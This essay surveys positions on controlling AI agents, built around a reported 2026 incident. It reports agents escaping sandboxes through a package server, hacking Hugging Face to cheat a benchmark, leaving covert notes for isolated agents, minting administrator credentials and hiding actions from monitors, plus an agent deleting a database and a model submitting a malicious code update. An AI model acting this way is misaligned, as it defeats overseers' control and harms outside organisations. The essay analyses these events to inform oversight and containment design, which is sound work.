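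Thorstad is more optimistic about training than the July evidence justifies. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan when asked about it, but not that an agent would reject one during a long task. But OpenAI found that such behaviour fell sharply when it added its commercial instructions and software, which supports Thorstad's view that having a goal does not in itself make a model behave badly.

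### How much of the argument survives

Tarsney offers a partial defence. He treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about or make more or less likely. If one position lets an agent do everything another position does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But many positions cannot be ranked this way. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable benefits from being able to rule out the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes disappointing benefits from being able to make its favourite more likely. Nobody can say which position an agent would prefer without knowing which kind of agent it is.

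Tarsney thinks the argument is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. He thinks it is much less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about degree, using the example of states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors.

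Other critics question more basic parts of the argument. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, there is less reason to expect agents to resist correction. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts can support it.

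Most of this debate is about whether AI would permanently disempower humanity, but a loss of control can be much smaller than that. People cannot reliably stop an agent in a data centre if it has a goal that would be served by interfering with their attempts to stop it, an easy way to interfere, and nothing in its goals or instructions that outweighs the gain. Neither Thorstad nor Gallow shows that this combination is rare. Gallow's finding about desires lends the worry some support, since he accepts that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change her desires.

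Developers cannot tell whether an agent will evade control just from knowing that it has a goal or that its task is harmless. Gallow says that finding out requires empirical work on what future systems will desire, if they desire anything at all. This is a stronger argument for delaying agents whose dispositions nobody has yet tested well than for a permanent ban.

### Proposals to forbid or delay full autonomy

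In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people increases as they give up more control. They say nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, but add that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on how people are involved. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position and objects in particular to systems that could set their own objectives without responsible human oversight.

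Mitchell and colleagues' definition makes it hard to decide which agents a ban should cover. In July, OpenAI's agents wrote and ran code that took them beyond the constraints OpenAI had set. They were therefore fully autonomous in practice, although OpenAI had not intended to let them reach the internet. A ban that covers only what developers intend would miss such cases, while one that covers everything an agent is capable of would apply to many coding agents whose operators impose limits, because those agents might get past the limits with enough skill.

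In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would develop theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain the answers are. Because the system would have no task to complete in the outside world, it would have nothing to gain by preventing a stop in the worked example.

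Researchers could use such a system to suggest explanations and experiments. It could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the risk was too high. But someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answers, so the proposal would still need rules about what people may connect to the system. The proposal also depends on training being able to produce a system without hidden goals, which developers would have to verify.

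The idea of slowing down reached the heads of the leading AI companies in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outside evaluators do not by themselves slow development, so the companies had committed to the easiest part of the plan.

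### The costs of waiting, and the problem of rivals

Waiting to build capable agents has drawbacks. Tarsney notes that agents able to carry out complex plans on their own could be enormously valuable because they could take over human work. An agent that must often ask permission saves less labour, and a Scientist AI that only answers questions still needs people to run the experiments. Delay could also hold back cyber defence. OpenAI has used agents to find weaknesses in its own systems, and less capable agents might have missed some of them.

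The most common practical objection is that rivals will build such agents anyway. If only the cautious companies stop, the most capable agents will belong to the developers least worried about them. The cautious companies will also lose revenue, staff and influence over how the technology develops. A government can make the same argument about other countries.

People who favour delay can reply that this is a reason to coordinate, and that coordinating may be easier here than in an ordinary arms race. An agent that escapes control threatens its own developer too, whereas a weapon mainly threatens the other side. A company that believed this would see little to gain from building such an agent first. Training the most advanced models also takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so relatively few organisations would have to agree. Even an imperfect agreement could give researchers more time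 to learn how to test agents' dispositions.

This reply is only as convincing as the argument for danger. A rival who agrees with Thorstad will see a large market and little risk, and will have no reason to stop. Countries and companies would also need a way to check that others were keeping to the agreement. The objection is therefore strong against one company stopping permanently on its own, but weaker against a short pause after an incident, when the company has a specific fault to find and can say what would allow work to resume.

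### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it later described in *Path to Astra*. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

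OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got past its network restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company barred internet access for this training.

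Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and some found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found and that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though routes that take more skill may exist. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

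The September pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training at short notice and use the time to find serious faults. But it was far shorter than the delay that supporters of this view want. OpenAI described software patches, tighter network restrictions and better systems for monitoring and shutdown. These changes make escape harder to achieve or easier to notice, but they do not address the first premise, that training may have given the agents goals that escape would serve.

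## The view that limited access and ordinary management are enough

Some writers think patches and tighter networks are most of what is needed, though these look like half-measures to people who think agents may have the wrong goals. A shop does not have to prove that a new cashier is honest before letting them work the till, because it can lock the safe, count the takings every evening and have a manager sign off refunds. These writers think people can manage agents in much the same way, and can start before anyone knows how to give an agent exactly the right goals.

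### The case for treating agents like staff

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues for this view in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025). He was responding to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition might force organisations to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checking. Lee thinks they overlook how much experience people have with delegation. He argues that anyone who hires an employee risks that the person will pursue their own interests, but organisations have developed ways of supervising staff that work well enough, though they are not free or perfect.

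When he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, he was disappointed by its requests for permission to run commands that could do damage. He often did not understand what a command was for, and he soon got tired of the requests and gave blanket approval to many common ones. He was more impressed that Claude Code could reach only the files in the folder where it was working. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further by running each copy of the agent on a separate virtual machine, so users had less need to approve individual steps.

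Lee thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to people. An employee does many jobs in a week, and strict access rules get in the way because nobody can predict which files each job will need. With agents, an operator can start a fresh copy for every task and give it only what that task requires, which usually doesn't include real user data. If the result is poor, the operator deletes the copy and tries again.

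People review the result before it affects anything outside the sandbox. Software companies already run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read each change, release it to a few users first, and keep a record so that they can undo it. Lee sees the same sequence of proposal, review and execution when companies build factories or scientists plan clinical studies. An agent might one day design a factory in five minutes, but construction would still take months, so a week checking the design would add little delay. He therefore doubts that competition will force banks or drug companies to abandon human review. They could already move faster by checking less, but they choose not to because a serious mistake would cost them more.

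Lee accepts the research showing that models sometimes deceive users when they have conflicting goals. He considers scheming manageable, since organisations already guard against people who make decisions for selfish reasons. But he says he does not really believe in superintelligence, and one reader pointed out that his argument relies heavily on this, because a sandbox holds only an agent that can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans.

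Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks separate a more capable AI from its effects on the world, so he expects those effects to take decades. If he is right, organisations have time to learn from their mistakes. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), calls the claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

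### What the restrictions prevent and what they cost

Even an agent with no interest in escaping can do a great deal of damage if it has more access than it needs. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Under least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs, an agent doing routine work could not have deleted backups, whatever it concluded about the problem. The drawback is that somebody has to work out beforehand what the task requires. If they allow too little, the agent gets stuck, and if this happens often they will be tempted to allow too much.

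When each agent logs in under its own identity, an overseer can see which agent did what and can cut off one without interrupting the others. Revoking the credential that OpenAI's agents shared for the package server, by contrast, would have interrupted every agent that used it. Separate identities hardly affect what an agent can do, but they make work for the operator, who may have to create and retire thousands of them a day.

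Credentials should also be narrow and expire quickly. One that can read a single folder for an hour is of little use to someone who finds it the next day. The Hugging Face credentials that agents found in July might have been worthless if they had expired quickly. But quick expiry makes long tasks more fragile, because the work stops if nobody renews the credential. It also gives no protection against an agent that controls the system issuing the credentials. On 19 July, agents got far enough to create new administrator credentials for themselves.

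Agents that are supposed to work separately should not share a service that any of them can write to, because one can leave a message there for another. The safest arrangement is to give each agent its own copy of whatever it needs, but this takes more storage and prevents agents from reusing files that others have already fetched. A shared service that agents can only read from needs less storage, but it is hard to be sure that they cannot leave anything on it. OpenAI removed the shared credential when it rebuilt the package server, and within two days agents had found another way to leave notes on it.

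A network that blocks outbound traffic by default lets an agent contact only the destinations on an approved list. This protects other companies as well as the operator, but it is probably the restriction that most hinders an agent whose job is research, since nobody can list in advance every site that might be useful. The protection also depends on what the approved destinations can reach. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked an agent's attempt to go online, but the agent then got out through the package server, which had internet access so that it could download software.

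This is why security engineers want layers that fail independently. If an operator has three barriers that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts. If all three depend on the same server, they can fail together once in ten. Even one in a thousand is not very reassuring for a test on the scale of OpenAI's, because the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and agents that share discoveries will have a better chance. Separate layers also cost more to build and maintain, and each will sometimes block legitimate work.

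### An agent that installs software and files a report

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to chart the company's sales for the last quarter. The agent has to install a charting program, read the sales figures and file a report in the company's document system. It might request all the access in the first column below.

| What the agent asks for | What the task needs | What an overseer can revoke without stopping the work |
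|---|---|---|
| Internet access, to download the charting program | Permission to read from a store of approved programs | Internet access from the start; the store once the program works |
| Administrator rights on its machine | Permission to install programs inside its own sandbox | That permission once the program works |
| A login for the sales database | A copy of last quarter's totals, without customers' names | The login from the start |
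| An account on the document system | A credential that can add one file to one folder and expires that evening | The credential, if the analyst is willing to file the report by hand |
| Email, to ask colleagues questions | A way to send questions to the analyst | Email from the start |
| A connection to the model that runs it | The same connection, carrying nothing else | Nothing |

Once the charting program works, the agent needs only its sandbox, the connection to its model and permission to add one file to one folder. It could still get the figures wrong or write something misleading, so somebody should read the report before relying on it. But it could not damage the database or contact another company without breaking through a barrier.

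Suppose the figures are in an unusual format and the agent needs a second program that is not in the store. It has to stop and ask the analyst. If the analyst replies in ten minutes, the delay matters little, but if the analyst has gone home, the report will be a day late. After a few such delays, someone may decide to connect the store to the internet so that agents can fetch whatever they need. This would be convenient and easy to justify, but it would recreate the main weakness in OpenAI's arrangement.

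Organisations could instead widen an agent's access as it proves reliable. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording an agent's goals and permissions before it starts, requiring approval for risky actions, and reducing supervision as its record improves. They give the example of an agent that answers customers' emails, but they do not test their proposal. A good record on solvable tasks may also reveal little about how an agent will behave when it cannot complete a task. The agents that used the message board in July mostly had tasks they could not complete.

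### How the view fares against the July incident

Defenders of this view can explain much of what happened without mentioning superintelligence, by pointing to the shared credential, the monitors that OpenAI did not run and its decision to continue the test after the alert of 27 June. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, denies that the lesson is that AI went rogue and warns that hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Anil Seth, whom Marcus (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, thinks the incident shows a need to "massively improve" evaluation and sandboxing.

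Critics point out that agents regained network access even after the repairs. The rebuilt server seemed to hold at first, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. By 8 July agents were online again through a weakness that OpenAI had not known about, so patching known flaws, however diligently, would not have closed it.

Defenders can reasonably reply that least privilege is supposed to limit the damage when something fails for a reason nobody foresaw. If staff had copied approved software onto a package server with no internet access, the unknown flaw would not have given agents access to the internet through that server. OpenAI did not know about the flaw, but it knew that it had connected the server to the internet and let agents with no internet access of their own use it. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from the agents' research environment.

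The critics have a stronger case when they look beyond that one server. Agents also exploited unknown flaws at Hugging Face, a working company that had not agreed to take part in a test. In September another agent got past network restrictions that OpenAI had tightened after July. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed three attacks by its models on other organisations' systems, and that Meta disclosed a similar one. The industry's normal precautions were probably inadequate for agents this good at hacking, since it is unlikely that all these developers were unusually careless.

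Limited access and ordinary management may be enough, but they are harder to get right than this view suggests. A company can protect itself against a dishonest employee with locks and audits because one person has limited time and skill, and usually fears getting caught. An agent may try thousands of approaches without getting tired. To contain it, an operator needs security that could stop a team of professional hackers already inside the building, and few organisations have that.

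Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, takes a much more pessimistic view of the incident. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but he was speaking only for himself. He argues that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, agents may get better at hiding what they do, and operators will find it harder to learn from small failures before a large one.

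### What its holders have written since

Lee's tone has changed a good deal. In *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark*, published in Understanding AI when the news broke in July, he urged organisations to patch vulnerabilities quickly. In August, he wrote that AI companies "may struggle to keep their models on the straight and narrow", because trial-and-error training creates temptations to misbehave. He also thinks misbehaviour may become harder to detect as models get smarter. But he stresses that many of the attacks involved models without their usual protections against hacking, and that the publicly available versions would almost certainly refuse to carry them out.

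One case Lee reports fits his earlier essay well. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to a real open-source software project, and the project's owner spotted the problem and rejected the update. Lee had recommended this kind of ordinary review in 2025. However, this is only one case, and the owner might have missed the malicious code if they had been busier or if it had been better disguised.

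Narayanan and Kapoor have kept more of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they call the incidents "primarily a security story" and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They still think an extra dollar spent on control is likely to do more good than one spent on alignment, the effort to give models the right goals. They also see the incidents as evidence that problems with AI appear gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

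This last argument is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were online, although they hardly hid what they were doing, so developers may get little warning when agents hide their activity well.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit several mistakes. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing before release. They also underplayed how uneven AI progress is, which led them to underestimate how quickly models could improve at hacking. They now say that security for agents is "not a solved problem" and that control will keep up only if developers invest in it. They call for research into better methods, tools that make existing methods usable, and changes inside companies so that people use them. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. In 2025 they had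 argued that control needed no technical breakthroughs. They have not quite withdrawn that claim, since research can succeed without a breakthrough, but they are now asking for considerably more than ordinary management.

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, takes a similar middle position. Hindustan Times quotes her as saying that people need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones, covering both the AI and the system around it.

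### OpenAI's security repairs

OpenAI's plan of action reads much like a defender's list. OpenAI says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever, but that nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable. Its main changes are these:

- It is restricting outbound traffic across its research systems to approved destinations. Technical controls bar high-risk work from any direct or indirect internet access except through a service that supplies stored copies of online material.
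- Untrusted code from a model must run in a virtual machine that limits access to the computer underneath. Two separate sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one around the larger group of machines.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers an easier way out.
- It is using its own models to look for weaknesses and to check regularly that the barriers still work, since staff can open a gap by accident when they change something else.

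The plan also covers monitoring and faster shutdown. In principle, these changes address the faults that mattered most in July, especially the package server that became a way around the network controls. When OpenAI published the plan in August, it said several of the changes were still in progress, and it devoted far more space to networks than to credentials.

OpenAI reports that the wider response, which included pausing some training, took substantial engineering effort and caused significant costs and delays to its most advanced research. In late August, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls while other work waited for further upgrades. A company with less money, or with a competitor close behind, might well wait for an incident of its own before spending as much.

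Outsiders have checked what happened in the incident more thoroughly than they have checked the repairs. OpenAI (2026) said in its July announcement that CrowdStrike, a security company it had hired to assist its lawyers, was helping it confirm what the models had done in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. CrowdStrike also helped identify changes that OpenAI should make. That advice is useful, but it is not an independent test of whether the finished repairs work.

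MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts to understand how the agents behaved. The investigators had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they published in October.

The most informative test so far is OpenAI's own, in which it had agents try to break out before it resumed training. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking for such failures and reporting them, but agents were still getting out more than two months after the attack, when the company had strong reason to take containment seriously. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked their systems down quickly, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what agents can do. When a barrier fails through a flaw nobody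 knew about, the operator can limit the damage only if somebody notices the failure.

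## The view that people must approve or supervise what agents do

Noticing a failure helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June OpenAI's responders worked out what agents were doing with the package server, but the test continued. Some people therefore want a named person to approve an agent's most important actions, or to supervise the agent closely enough to step in. They would keep limits on access, but also make someone accountable for what the agent does within those limits.

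### Why keep a person in the decision

The simplest reason to require human approval is accountability. A court can't make an agent pay compensation, and an employer gains little by dismissing one. If a named manager has to approve a payment, the manager has a reason to check it carefully, and a customer who loses money knows whom to ask.

A person can also use judgement where no rule applies, and an agent's written instructions cannot cover every such case in advance. In April, an agent deleted a company's database and backups, and few people would have needed a written rule to stop it.

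Approval also gives people a chance to stop something they could not undo. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one action out of 200, a reviewer catches 80% of these mistakes, and each review costs £5 in time and delay. If the mistake is permanent and costs £10,000, a review prevents an average loss of 1/200 × £10,000 × 0.8 = £40, well above its cost. If someone can fix the mistake for £50, a review prevents an average loss of only 20p and isn't worth £5. But if the reviewer is tired and catches only 10% of mistakes, a review prevents an average loss of £5 even when the mistake is permanent, so it only breaks even.

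This calculation assumes that mistakes are accidental. A misaligned agent might describe its plan in whatever way gets it approved, and the reviewer would then catch far fewer than 80% of the actions that matter.

### Deciding which actions wait

In May 2026 researchers, companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles. The last, which has no legal force, is human oversight. They accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task, so they recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is.

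Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants organisations to define checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond a boundary the user has set.

Approval before the agent acts is the most demanding arrangement. The agent has to pause, show a person what it proposes to do and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Bengio and colleagues find that several commercial platforms already work this way. LangChain's software for building agents, for example, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. The reviewer also needs enough information to disagree, and the time and authority to refuse.

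Under live supervision, the agent keeps working while a person watches. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The supervisor needs a stop mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with, so Bengio and colleagues want developers to build it outside the agent's own reasoning. They also describe a scheme from IBM that lets supervisors slow the agent's use of tools or isolate sensitive resources, and reserves permanent shutdown for critical cases.

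Batch review, in which a person checks a group of actions together, perhaps at the end of the day, suits actions that are minor and still reversible. It works only if staff can undo the actions they reject, and Google Cloud has called for software that bundles an agent's actions so that people can reverse them all at once.

An audit cannot prevent the actions it reviews, but it can show who allowed them and reveal patterns nobody noticed at the time. It requires complete records that the agent cannot alter. Auditors should also compare the agent's explanations with its actions, because research by Anthropic suggests that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

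Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. They also report that AI companies warn of approval fatigue, which is another reason to ask for approval rarely.

### One agent's working day

Suppose a chain of three bicycle shops has an agent that deals with customers, suppliers and the website. The manager might divide up its day like this:

| Time | What the agent does | What a person does | Why |
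|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Sorts the night's emails | Audits a sample once a month | A misfiled email does little harm and is easy to find |
| 08:30 | Answers 40 questions about opening hours and orders | Reviews a batch at the end of the day | The shop can send a correction |
| 09:40 | Orders £180 of inner tubes from the usual supplier | Checks the day's orders together at 16:00 | The supplier accepts cancellations until 17:00 |
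| 10:15 | Proposes to change a supplier's bank details, after an email asking for this | Approves or refuses first | The stakes are high, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover |
| 11:30 | Proposes a refund of £900 | Approves or refuses first | The manager has set a limit of £200 |
| 13:00 | Changes prices on the website | Watches, and can stop it | Customers see mistakes at once, but staff can restore the old prices |
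| 14:20 | Proposes to delete 3,000 old customer records | Approves or refuses first | Nobody could get the records back |
| 15:10 | Drafts a reply to a customer who says a brake failed and injured her | Approves, edits or refuses first | The matter is sensitive, and no rule covers it |
| 15:45 | Starts sending ten times as many messages as usual | Investigates after the software pauses the agent | The behaviour is out of the ordinary |

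The manager can handle four decisions in advance and one pause. At 10:15 she telephones the supplier on a number she already has. At 14:20 she finds that some of the records belong to customers whose bicycles are still under warranty, so she has the agent archive them instead. The draft at 15:10 may be polite and accurate but miss the main point, that other customers may have the same brake.

Whether these safeguards work depends on how the software applies them. If the £200 limit covers each refund separately, the agent can pay £900 in five instalments of £180 without asking anyone. The limit should apply to the total, and a program outside the agent should enforce it.

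An agent that can get around the program doesn't have to ask for approval. Even if a rule had required approval for every outside connection in July, nobody would have received a request they could refuse. People who want approvals therefore also need the access restrictions described in the previous view. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their ten principles, which deal with agents that are malfunctioning, misused or compromised, and leave aside agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals.

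### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well this requirement works for agents.

Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider must make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate", so the standard varies with the system.

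Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but Article 14 covers only the high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU laws already regulate. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which include the administration of justice and access to education. The bicycle shops' agent and an agent taking a hacking test would probably not be high-risk.

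The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues say a key reason was that the technical standards meant to explain what companies must do were late.

### Does Article 14 fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 fits agents badly. It relies on an overseer being able to follow what a system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse it. They doubt that overseers can do either when agents work faster than people and interact with one another. A kill switch triggered by certain events requires somebody to specify those events in advance, which is difficult for an agent in a situation nobody has met before. Overseers can't restore an earlier state if the agent has done something irreversible. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can be expensive and can remove an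 agent's main advantage, which is that it works without supervision.

Some of these problems have partial answers. A person with a stop button can react to events that nobody specified, if they notice them. Requiring approval before an irreversible action lets people block a mistake that they could not undo later. Agents are also not always hard to follow, as the plain language of the July messages shows. It is harder to say whether people could read enough of what a large group of agents writes.

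Cihon, in *Chilling autonomy*, is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that policymakers can already use laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime to steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. On this view, oversight doesn't depend on Article 14 alone. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to add an approval step even if no law requires one.

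The more serious weakness that Gardhouse and colleagues identify concerns deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for deployers to carry out. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. They must also follow the provider's instructions, but it isn't clear that this general duty obliges them to set up complex oversight measures. A hospital could therefore buy a system designed for careful supervision but supervise it much less carefully.

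A company that builds an agent on another developer's model has to help users interpret the agent's output and understand its limits, but the developer may not have to give the company enough information to do so. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models lists loss of control as a risk, yet offers little guidance on how to keep agents under control.

### The military precedent

The US military has had a written policy on human judgement and autonomous weapons since 2012. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, but an autonomous one can select and engage targets by itself once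 someone has activated it. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It also argues that talk of a "loop" wrongly suggests continuous supervision, whereas people exercise their judgement by authorising force before they deploy the weapon.

The 2023 text has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If it has lost contact, it can't get that input and must end the engagement. This rule does not require a weapon that can still keep within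 its limits to stop just because it has lost contact.

Civilian operators could adopt a stricter version of the rule. If the bicycle shops' agent lost contact with the manager, it could go on answering routine questions, but it should not take the silence as permission to delete records.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the 2023 revision of the US policy for deleting several references to "loss of control". At least some of the deleted passages concerned outsiders taking over a weapon, which is a different danger from operators being unable to direct their own weapon. The clinic prefers the word "control" because it covers both a person's judgement and the physical act of carrying it out.

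The directive's wording may also have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline*. A separate document on choosing targets, which the Pentagon revised in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was describing present practice and the document a possible future, so the two statements are compatible, but together they suggest that supervision could replace approval.

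Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover agents like those in the July incident even if the military ran them. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is a closer precedent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under the instruction, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The developers remain fully accountable for the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

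### When one agent hands work to another

Approvals become harder to organise when an agent delegates. Suppose the shops' agent passes a set of product photographs to a second agent at a design company, which hires a third to write captions. Each agent can pass on a task and some of the access needed for it, but not accountability for the result, because no agent had that to begin with. The manager is accountable for having set the agent to work, and the design company is accountable for how it runs its own agents.

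Bengio and colleagues assign oversight of a chain of agents to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks and collects the results. Whoever controls the computers an agent acts on is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. This may be the company using the agent, the platform's supplier, or both.

For human approval to work, its limits must still apply when one agent delegates to another. If the manager has allowed the agent to edit photographs, the second agent should not gain access to customer records just because they would make its task easier. Requests for approval also have to reach a person. The second agent's "user" is the first agent, so a system that asks the user to confirm a deletion may get its answer from the first agent. The record would then show an approval that nobody at either company had given.

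When two companies each run an orchestration layer, they need to agree beforehand who can stop the whole job. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands and argue that requiring each provider to disclose information to the next does not solve it. In July the division of responsibility was simpler because OpenAI had launched all the agents itself. But no orchestration layer had arranged their cooperation on the message boards, and an operator can't check permissions at a handover it doesn't know about.

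### A person to take the blame

Critics object that the human approver may serve mainly to take the blame. A clerk who has to review 300 payments an hour has 12 seconds for each. If the clerk rejects too many, the work falls behind and a supervisor complains. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the company can point to the clerk's name in the record. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This arrangement may be worse than having no approver, because the company looks careful and the people who designed the system escape scrutiny.

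Defenders can reply that this is an argument against sham approval, and that employers can tell sham approval from real approval in advance. Employers can check whether the approver sees what the agent will do or only the agent's summary of it, and whether the approver has time to investigate and can refuse without being punished for the delay. They can also put a few bad requests among the real ones and see whether anyone rejects them. If the approver fails these tests through no fault of their own, whoever set the workload is to blame.

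This reply is convincing about who deserves blame, but companies may still assign it differently. An employer usually controls the workload and the records, and has an interest in blaming the clerk. The law can help by keeping the developer and the deployer liable even when an individual has approved the action, much as the Pentagon's software instruction keeps its developers accountable.

The same reasoning applies to the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that OpenAI's test did not need to stop. They bear some responsibility for the advice, but OpenAI has not said whether it had given them any rule about when to stop a test, or what would have happened to them if they had stopped one without good reason.

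## The view that agents must be built to accept correction

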